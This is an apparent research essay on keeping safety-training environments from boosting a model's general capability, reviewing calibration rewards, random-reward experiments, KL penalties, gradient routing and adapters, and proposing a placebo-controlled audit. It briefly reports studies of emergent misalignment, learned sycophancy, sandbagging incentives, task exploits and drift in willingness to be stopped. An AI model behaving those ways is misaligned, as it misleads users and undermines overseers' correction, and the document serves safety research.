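But it still earns more by telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the answers are right. A model that always reports 0.6 expects −0.24. Another model can sort the answers into two equal groups, one with 90% right and one with 30% right, and report those figures. It expects

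$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.3 \times 0.7\right) = -0.15$$

The obvious way for a model to sort its answers is to rework the questions and look for mistakes. Rewarding this rewards general reasoning, even though the reward is based on the confidence report.

The designer could go further and reward only the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, leaving out refinement. A grader can't compute this part from one attempt, because a single answer given with 60% confidence is either right or wrong. It has to group many answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time can then get a perfect score by reporting 60% for every answer, even though those reports don't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

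Damani and colleagues' experiment with masking came close to this useless result, even though it used the full Brier score. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the Brier score, written as an error so that lower is better, was 0.24. A model that reported 62% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.53, and random guessing would give 0.5. A separate model that they trained to judge answers reached 0.66, so the answers did contain signs of error that a model could learn to find. Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier training on correctness left a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge help each other.

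The useful part of calibration therefore relies on general competence. But recognizing some errors may depend less on being able to solve the problem. Damani and colleagues deleted one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of their training questions. A model can notice that evidence is missing even if it couldn't reason well from that evidence. A designer who wants little spillover into general capability could use questions where most wrong answers are wrong for reasons like missing evidence. This would still train careful reading, but probably less problem-solving than asking the model to find errors in hard mathematics.

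### Adding calibration to an ordinary reward

Damani and colleagues' own method does not try to avoid paying for accuracy. It adds the Brier reward to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

For an honest model, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>. This always rises with accuracy, so failing on purpose no longer increases it. Going from 60% to 80% accuracy raises the expected reward by 0.28, from 0.36 to 0.64, whereas the ordinary reward would rise by only 0.20. In theory, adding this calibration term therefore strengthens the incentive to become more accurate over that range.

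The log score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit, so they can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. In a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, a model trained with the log score soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. A model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On the reading questions, the log score didn't cause this problem, but it did slightly worse than the Brier score.

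In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 reading questions from the HotpotQA dataset, then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, common sense, maths and science. To calculate calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so 0 is the best score.

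| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness first, then Brier on the confidence alone | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 |

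Rewarding correctness alone made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Adding the Brier term cut calibration error on those questions by more than half. It also let the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training task.

The 2.9-point rise in accuracy on the other six sets, from 53.3% to 56.2%, could be spillover. But a company would probably have trained on correctness anyway, so a designer should judge what the calibration term contributed by comparing models trained with and without it. Damani and colleagues' results allow four such comparisons, all on questions unlike those used in training.

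| Starting model and training questions | Accuracy without the Brier term | Accuracy with it | Calibration error without | Calibration error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, reading | 50.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, reading | 65.5% | 65.6% | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The calibration error fell by at least 40% every time, while accuracy rose once, fell twice and stayed about the same once. This is close to the intended result of differential training, and it suggests that adding a safety reward to training that would happen anyway could work, with less effort than building a separate environment. But the tests included no programming or AI research, no model had more than 8 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues were trying to preserve accuracy rather than limit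 it. They also acknowledge that calibration on unfamiliar questions is still often poor.

The model trained with the Brier term kept most of its calibration gain without long reasoning. It normally wrote an analysis of its doubts before giving a confidence, and used 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A model trained on correctness alone used 92 tokens and had an error of 0.37. They shortened the answers only during testing, so capping answer length during training might work differently, but calibration looks like one of the better skills to try it on.

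Better confidence reports can also improve a model's answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighted each answer's vote by its confidence, and got higher accuracy than with an ordinary majority vote. A developer could do this with any well-calibrated model, even if calibration training hadn't made single answers more accurate. A spillover test that measures only single-answer accuracy would miss this gain.

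### Changing the reward without changing the prompts

A narrow reward helps only if the reward determines what the model learns. Yin and colleagues ran the most direct test of this in the literature by varying the prompts and the reward separately. The maths and chat runs described earlier used 5,000 prompts each. The maths reward was an automatic check of the final answer. The chat reward came from a reward model, which models human preferences and is not given the correct answers. They also tried the reward model on the maths prompts.

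The table includes AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation in which a judge model compares each response with a reference response and adjusts for length. The last row shows a model trained on maths and then on chat.

| Training | MATH500 | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
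| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Maths with answer check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 |

Neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference to maths and coding. Conversation improved a lot only with a reward model, and it improved much more with chat prompts than with maths prompts. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter model.

This suggests that a narrower reward alone may not prevent spillover. The reward affects the specific skill, but only if the prompts allow responses to differ in that skill. For example, a reward for good interpretability would probably have little effect on tasks where success depends only on whether the code works.

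Stopping early doesn't help either. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model already scored 83.5 on HumanEval, as high as after 5,000, but its conversation score was only 34.8, compared with 61.2 after 5,000. If a safety skill behaved like conversation, a short run would bring nearly all of the spillover and about half of the skill. The longer runs used both more prompts and more training steps, so it isn't clear which mattered.

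The last row of the table is more encouraging. Chat training after maths training added 18.9 points to conversation and only 1.9 to coding, whereas chat training on the base model added 23.8 points to coding. In a similar run that began with checked questions from the web, the later chat training raised conversation by 15.0 points and lowered coding by 1.9. MATH500 still rose by 3.4 and 2.4 points in the two runs, so chat training still brought some general gains, but most of them had come before it. This supports the earlier suggestion that spillover may be smaller in a frontier model, though Yin and colleagues tested only single responses of limited length, not long tasks with tools.

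### Random and wrong rewards

The rewards in those experiments carried some information about quality, but Shao and colleagues also tested rewards without it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and changed only how they decided which answers to reward. Rewarding correct answers raised MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points. When they picked problems that the model usually got wrong and rewarded its usual wrong answer, accuracy rose by 24.1 points. Rewarding any answer placed in the required box raised it by 13.8 points.

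Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the benefit depended on the test. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition. On the 2025 competition, whose questions postdate the model's training data, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better.

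Part of the explanation is that training moved the model towards a method it already used, writing Python code. Before any RL, 65% of its MATH-500 answers included code. About 61% of those answers were right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code. OLMo2-7B-SFT also wrote code in nearly all its answers, but it was less accurate with code than without, so more code would not have helped it.

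### Clipping, contamination and the starting model

Random rewards average out to nothing, but Shao and colleagues think they can still favour one method because of clipping, GRPO's cap on how far any one token's probability may move in a single round of updates. With a common setting, an update stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which is impossible to reach, while the lower limit is 0.72, which is easy to reach. Clipping therefore cuts off random decreases in its probability but not random increases. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, and both can apply. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

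When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved by chance and others got worse. Other researchers dispute that clipping explains the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable graders, describes evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. The rival explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it produces few wrong answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped updates under random rewards mostly change how varied the model's output is and extract no information from the reward.

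The model may also have seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which favours this explanation, reproduced the gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found little or no benefit in Llama. It also found that the official chat template sharply lowered the Qwen base models' starting scores, which makes any later gain look bigger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related objection to several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few examples, since prompting requires no training.

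Memorisation can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because they sometimes appear on problems the model could not have memorised. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. In one experiment, they trained two versions on the same stored answers and random rewards. One version came from the end of general training on web text, and the other from slightly later, after training had moved on to more selective, task-focused data. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Clipping and the quality of the answers can't by themselves account for the difference, since both versions were trained on the same answers and rewards.

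Individual runs varied widely around these averages. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but the best of its 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%. Most runs with random rewards improved little, which may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in OLMo models. A single run of a random-reward control could easily be misleading.

The prompt can also affect how much general reasoning improves. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. In a narrow safety environment, an instruction to plan carefully and check each step could have a similar effect. The designer might want to leave such instructions out, even if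 the grader never rewards planning or checking.

### Elicitation or new ability

*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause of these gains is still an open question, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. There is broad agreement that whether an uninformative reward helps depends largely on the starting model, and that almost any reward can appear effective on a benchmark older than the model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random rewards as a control, which is one form of placebo run.

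For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, elicitation explains much of the gain. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, Shao and colleagues report that irrelevant text in the prompt raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. A designer who sees a similar rise after safety training should therefore look for a prompt that produces the same rise in the original model.

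Correct rewards seem to do more. Under them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then gradually less, as its reasoning in prose improved. It also kept improving when Shao and colleagues gave no reward for answers containing Python. They take this as a sign of real learning. Yin and colleagues gave their models up to 32 attempts at each of 90 competition problems. RL raised the share solved at every number of attempts, so the training did more than make the models more consistent on problems they could already solve in a few tries. The ability may still not be new, because a base model might solve the same problems in 1,000 attempts.

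Elicited ability can still be dangerous, particularly if nobody knew it was there. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one version solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%. A model that scores low on AI research tasks before training may therefore still have a lot of ability that a safety environment could bring out. The models Shao and colleagues tested that had already been through RL gained very little from nearly any of the rewards, which is another reason to start from a model that has already been through ordinary RL.

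## Limiting how much of the model the training changes

Training on narrow tasks with a narrow reward can still strengthen a lot of general reasoning. A designer can therefore also specify how far the model's answers may move, which weights may change, or whether the general model changes at all. Whoever runs the training has to apply these limits, so they have no effect if a buyer leaves them out. Researchers developed nearly all of them for other purposes, such as keeping a model from losing abilities or becoming misaligned, so the evidence is again indirect.

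### Penalising change on unrelated prompts

The most common of these settings is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. RL with a KL penalty usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{env}},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{env}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

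where *D*<sub>env</sub> is the environment's prompts, *r* is the reward, π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model (normally a copy from before the training), and β sets the price of moving away from it.

Suppose the model switches off the suspected head in 20% of attempts before training and 80% after. This choice alone contributes 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83, to the divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.083, even though the model has learned exactly what the designer wanted. If the model has also become better at writing ordinary training code, the penalty doesn't register that change, because the environment contains no prompts for such code.

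The designer can change this by measuring the divergence on a different set of prompts, *D*<sub>other</sub>:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{env}},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{other}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The model gets no reward on these prompts and only has to keep answering them as it did before. The penalty no longer applies to changes in how the model responds to the switch-off test, but it does apply to changes in how it writes training code. It applies whether the answers get better or worse, so it discourages gains as well as losses.

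But it only puts a price on gains, and the price can be low. Suppose the model solves a share *p* of the unrelated tasks before training and *p*′ afterwards. By a standard inequality in information theory, the average divergence per response must be at least

$$p' \ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

| Success before | Success after | Smallest possible divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 0.002 |
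| 30% | 50% | 0.087 |
| 30% | 100% | 1.20 |
| 1% | 21% | 0.46 |

With β at 0.1, the KL penalty for improving from 30% to 50% on the unrelated tasks could be as little as 0.009 in reward, less than the model gains from one extra percentage point of success in the environment. The penalty for the same 20-point rise from 1% is at least five times as large. A KL penalty is therefore weakest against elicitation, where the model gets better at something it already does fairly often. The experiments with random rewards suggest that much of the spillover is elicitation.

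The inequality can also serve as a check. If the divergence on a set of AI research prompts stays below 0.087 per response, the model can't have gone from 30% to 50% on them. One proposal is therefore to raise β until the divergence falls below a limit chosen in advance. The guarantee covers only those prompts and the sampling settings used to measure the divergence. Changes of wording also add to the divergence, so a long response can exceed the limit without any gain in ability. A limit strict enough to be useful might also stop the model from learning the safety skill.

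### Experiments on selective generalisation

The best evidence for applying a penalty on unrelated prompts comes from work on alignment. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to train a model on something useful without also spreading bad behaviour. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They wanted to keep the bad advice within medicine, and had about 300 examples of helpful, harmless answers to help protect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

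Mixing those examples into the training data made the model slightly less aligned outside medicine. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers. Mixing probably did worse than the penalty because it teaches one fixed answer per prompt, which a model can memorise, while the penalty compares all the probabilities the model assigns.

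In the second experiment, Gemma-2b-it learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which any answer the user proposed was correct. It became better at the maths but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. To prevent this, Azarbal and colleagues used examples of an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, though results varied widely over six training seeds. Only examples about greatest common divisors protected the model on that topic. If capability gains behave similarly, a penalty on trivia questions won't stop a model from getting better at debugging training runs, so the designer needs to include AI research tasks among the unrelated prompts.

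Gradient projection did best in that experiment. It removes from each update the part that lines up with the gradient on the protected data. A designer could instead remove the part that lines up with the AI research gradient. In the earlier two-weight example, skill A had the gradient (3, 1) and AI research had (1, 2). Subtracting the shared part leaves (2, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 2). A step of 0.01 now leaves the AI research loss unchanged to first order and lowers skill A's loss by 0.05 instead of 0.10, so the model learns skill A half as fast. Projection would probably also miss some spillover, as the gradients did in Yang and colleagues' runs.

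The maths training also improved the model at finding remainders, which the data never explicitly mentioned. Azarbal and colleagues wanted that kind of spread, since they were not trying to limit capability. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* is also about behaviour. It evaluates four constraints on training, including a KL penalty, for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It also tests whether the model still learns harmless tasks well, and a safety environment would need a similar test.

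Working with the same medical data in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty beat mixing. They needed the penalty to force the model into a narrow solution because the general one was more stable and fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights. This result also concerned misbehaviour, but something similar may happen with skills. "Check your work" could be easier to learn than "check your work when it involves attention heads". That would explain why such narrow puzzles improved mathematics, and it would mean that designers can't count on narrow tasks alone to produce a narrow skill.

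### Little forgetting doesn't mean little spillover

RL keeps a model fairly close to where it started, even without a penalty for moving away. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with imitation of worked examples by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. As the model improved at the new task, its performance on six benchmarks of earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but fell with imitation.

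The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, no measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by the fact that RL learns from the model's own answers. They prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the model that always succeeds and diverges least from the original. Suppose the original model solves a task in 20% of its attempts. The nearest model that always solves it gives the same correct answers in the same relative proportions and drops the rest, and its divergence from the original is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

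This is only weak evidence that spillover is small, because the study counted only drops on the older benchmarks as forgetting. A model that had become much better at programming would have passed. Performance hardly moved in either direction, which is mildly reassuring, but only one of the six benchmarks tested coding, and the other five could mask a gain there.

A model can improve a lot even if training keeps it close to the original. One that already solves half of a set of coding problems needs a divergence from the original of only ln 2, about 0.69, to solve them all. Huan and colleagues' maths training, which also improved coding, fits this pattern.

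### Few changed weights don't mean little spillover either

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten models before and after RL. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, and the changed weights were spread over nearly every layer. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs and updated only those changed weights, they got almost exactly the same models, with slightly better scores. A designer who froze all the other weights would presumably get the same spillover into general capability.

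One of the ten models was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason by applying RL directly to a base model. About 86% of its 671 billion weights stayed the same, but about 94 billion changed, and the resulting model was not narrowly specialized.

Training also tends to change the same weights regardless of its subject. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model on a general set of preferences and a copy of it on maths answers. Of the weights that changed in the maths run, 67.1% had also changed in the preference run, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. This makes it less likely that training a safety skill would change a separate set of weights. Adding a KL penalty barely affected how many weights changed.

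Shenfeld and colleagues doubt that the sparsity is real. They traced it to bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that very small updates are lost to rounding. When they ran the same training in a more precise format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. If they are right, the measured share of changed weights depends partly on rounding.

A very small change to a model can have a large effect on its capability. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three models with about 3 billion parameters for up to three attention heads whose removal, without any training, would improve performance on a given task. SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used in the search, though most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points. The number of changed weights or components is therefore a poor guide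 to spillover, and designers have to measure it on tasks.

### Deciding in advance where the learning goes

Another approach is to choose which weights may learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, set aside a region of the network and label some of the training data. The model makes its predictions with the whole network as usual. When it learns from a labelled example, a mask blocks the gradient outside the region, so only the region changes. In a simplified form, the update for example *x* is

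$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where *m*(*x*) is 1 for each weight that may learn from *x* and 0 for the others. (The original method masks the signals that flow back through a layer's outputs, which has a similar effect.) After training, the developer can delete the region and, ideally, remove only what it learned.

The region also tends to learn from related material that nobody labelled, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They routed the learning from the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's internal activity, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once the region has learned something useful, it helps with similar examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

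They mostly used the method to remove knowledge. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 virology-related words to one region of the model and then deleted that region. This did a lot of damage, raising the model's loss on ordinary web text even more than its loss on virology, but some further training on ordinary text repaired most of it. After they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss on virology was still 0.18 higher than at the start, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

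Cloud and colleagues ran one RL test, a simple game on a five-by-five grid in which the agent should walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The grader could see the outcome in only some episodes. In those episodes, they updated only the part of the network assigned to whichever object the agent had reached, and after training they used the diamond part alone. With labels for 5% of squares, the method did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. The test measured control over an agent's goals and provides little evidence about capability.

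Gradient routing could complement the mask on single steps from the reward section, since the mask controls which tokens cause an update and routing controls which part of the network is updated. In head-finding, the designer could send the learning from planning and debugging to a disposable region, keep the learning from the interpretability steps in the rest of the network, and delete the region at the end. The model would then plan and debug about as well as before training. Nobody has tried this. Absorption might help, since learning from unlabelled planning would tend to end up in the region along with learning from labelled planning. But it might also pull the interpretability skill into the region, because planning and interpretability always occur together.

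Later versions are better at isolating knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the gradients of the weights themselves and switch off the region reserved for that knowledge while the model learns from data known to be harmless. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and directed what it learned about biology to a region containing one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. At any given level of general performance, the model with this region removed knew less biology than models trained with the biology articles filtered out. The method made training about 5 or 6% less efficient.

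Unlabelled examples leaked very little. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but frontier models are thousands of times larger. Shilov and colleagues also trained every model from scratch, whereas training in a safety environment starts with a finished model.

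*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) comes closer to that situation, because it moves knowledge that a model already has. It works on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, and training on general text updates only the original experts, with the removable ones switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is then supposed to decay. Attention and the other shared parts stay frozen.

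General reasoning may be much harder to isolate than Spanish or virology. People can label text by those topics, but almost all text requires a model to keep track of a problem. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that abilities can be isolated. Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap, and no subset of the weights contains a target ability without also affecting general ones. The argument applies most directly to methods that search a finished model for the relevant weights. Gradient routing creates the separation during training, but it still has to work in a network with overlapping features. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a sparse mask doesn't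 show that a model contains causally independent modules.

### A separate specialist

The simplest way to keep the general model unchanged is not to train it. The designer can train a copy, or an adapter, and use it only for safety work. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the general model has no spillover, which neither a KL penalty nor gradient routing can guarantee.

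The specialist itself can still gain a lot of general capability. Training an adapter on head-finding may improve planning and debugging as much as training the whole model would. Keeping the adapter small doesn't prevent broad effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment with rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, in only a few layers. A company can limit the danger by controlling who uses the specialist and for what. If it runs the specialist on its own servers and accepts only safety tasks, the extra ability is unlikely to speed up AI research. But if it releases the adapter, anyone who has the original model can attach it and use the combination for anything.

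A specialist does fit how Redwood Research expects people to start relying on AIs. Redwood suggests that people could hand over some kinds of task completely while still supervising the AI closely on others, probably well before they hand over everything.

The arrangement fails if the specialist's outputs become training data for the general model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the outputs of one that had been through RL, and it matched the first model on both the new skill and the abilities retained. They concluded that these results depend on the set of answers a model learns to give, whichever algorithm teaches it. They didn't measure spillover into general capability, but there is no obvious reason why it would be different. In the grid-puzzle study, copying a stronger model's puzzle solutions was enough by itself to improve olympiad maths.

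This could easily happen by accident. A company that records its models' work for later training would have to leave out everything the specialist wrote, and transcripts that researchers publish could end up in anyone's training data. It would be safer to pass on only the specialist's conclusions, because a model would learn much less about how to investigate from a list of flaws in a safety argument than from the 40 pages of planning and checking that led to it. The company would also have to avoid using the specialist to grade the general model's attempts at other tasks, because the specialist's judgement would then shape the general model through the reward, even if no text was copied.

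Keeping the specialist separate also conflicts with part of Redwood's plan. Under that plan, the first AIs that people hand over to must make their successors wiser and more competent. If the specialist is one of those AIs, the next general model has to acquire its judgement somehow, most obviously by training on its work. That training would probably pass on some of the spillover too.

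## Auditing for spillover before release

Training can improve general capability even when the tasks, the reward and the update are all narrow. Before sharing an environment, its designer should therefore train a model on it and measure how much the model's general capability improves. No one is known to have published a spillover audit of this kind, so the procedure below is a proposal.

A capability audit can copy three steps from Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tested whether fine-tuning alters a model's disposition, such as its willingness to accept being stopped. Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differed by chance. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on increasing doses of harmful advice to check that the test could detect a real change. When the test found no change,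 Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed.

### Four versions of one model

The designer starts with a model that has already been through ordinary RL and compares four versions of it.

| Version | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Environment | RL in the safety environment |
| Placebo | RL on the same prompts with the same tools and compute, but with rewards handed out at random |
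| General | RL in an ordinary reasoning environment, with the same compute |

The total spillover is the environment version's score minus the original's. This is the relevant number for anyone worried about what the trained model can do.

Subtracting the placebo's score instead shows how much of the gain depends on the reward. The placebo is necessary because random rewards improved some Qwen models at maths nearly as much as correct ones did. If the environment and placebo versions improve equally at coding, a better grader won't reduce the spillover, because the grader isn't causing it. The designer would have to change the prompts, shorten the training or start from a model with less unused ability.

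The general version is a positive control, a run in which the designer expects a gain. If it doesn't improve on a coding test, the designer can't use that test in the audit. Either the test is too insensitive or this amount of training doesn't improve the model's coding, and in both cases a low spillover score is weak evidence that spillover is low. Following Kaplan's use of doses, the designer can also save and test checkpoints of the general version a quarter and halfway through training. If the tests detect its gain only at the end, they would probably miss spillover a quarter as large as the full gain.

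If the placebo decides the reward for each of eight attempts per task by coin toss, more than 99% of groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, so GRPO updates the model on nearly every task. The real run, however, gets no update from tasks on which every attempt fails. A fairer placebo matches the real run's success rate on each task. If three of eight attempts succeeded in the real run, the placebo rewards three of its own eight at random. It should choose them only from answers that the grader can read, so that both models learn the answer format.

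Because training runs differ by chance, the designer should train each of the three versions with at least five random seeds, for a total of at least 15 runs. The original needs no training but should answer every question several times. Comparing one half of those answers with the other is Kaplan's check for chance differences. The designer should also test the original with the best prompt they can find, to check for elicitation.

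The designer should write down the tests, the prompts, the length of training and the largest acceptable gain before seeing any results, because choices made afterwards can change the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found this with its measure of how long a task AI models can complete. As its tasks became too easy for new models, the results depended more on how METR analysed the data. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered some recent models' results by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

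### What to test

Convenient tests are enough for a transfer matrix, which helps a designer choose a skill. An audit of a finished environment needs tests that more closely resemble the work people care about, and it should cover five areas.

The best material for testing the safety skill is real work that the model can't have seen, such as interpretability problems that researchers have recently solved but not published. The researchers would grade each answer without knowing which version wrote it. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with general capability, and the four versions allow a similar check. If the general version gains almost as much on the interpretability problems as the environment version does, the problems mostly test general capability.

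Unrelated reasoning and coding are the easiest areas to test, because there are many questions with automatic checks. Long agent tasks take much more work. METR runs each task in its suite six times per model, for a total of about 1,000 runs, then looks for attempts that exploited a flaw in the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes one to two weeks or more. An audit with 15 trained models and the original would need about 16,000 runs, so most designers would have to use fewer or shorter tasks and accept a less precise result.

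AI research tasks matter most, and the audit should report each kind separately because an environment could greatly improve performance on one kind while barely moving the average. Performance already varies widely between kinds. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for running finished models. An average hid changes in Kaplan's preliminary run, where the overall score across seven dispositions stayed the same although two of them had clearly shifted.

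Tasks with automatic checks also tend to be tidier than real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI's internal tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests they should do as well on tasks 33 times as long. The comparison is rough, because METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. But the gap is a good reason to include some messy tasks, with unclear instructions and no guarantee of a solution.

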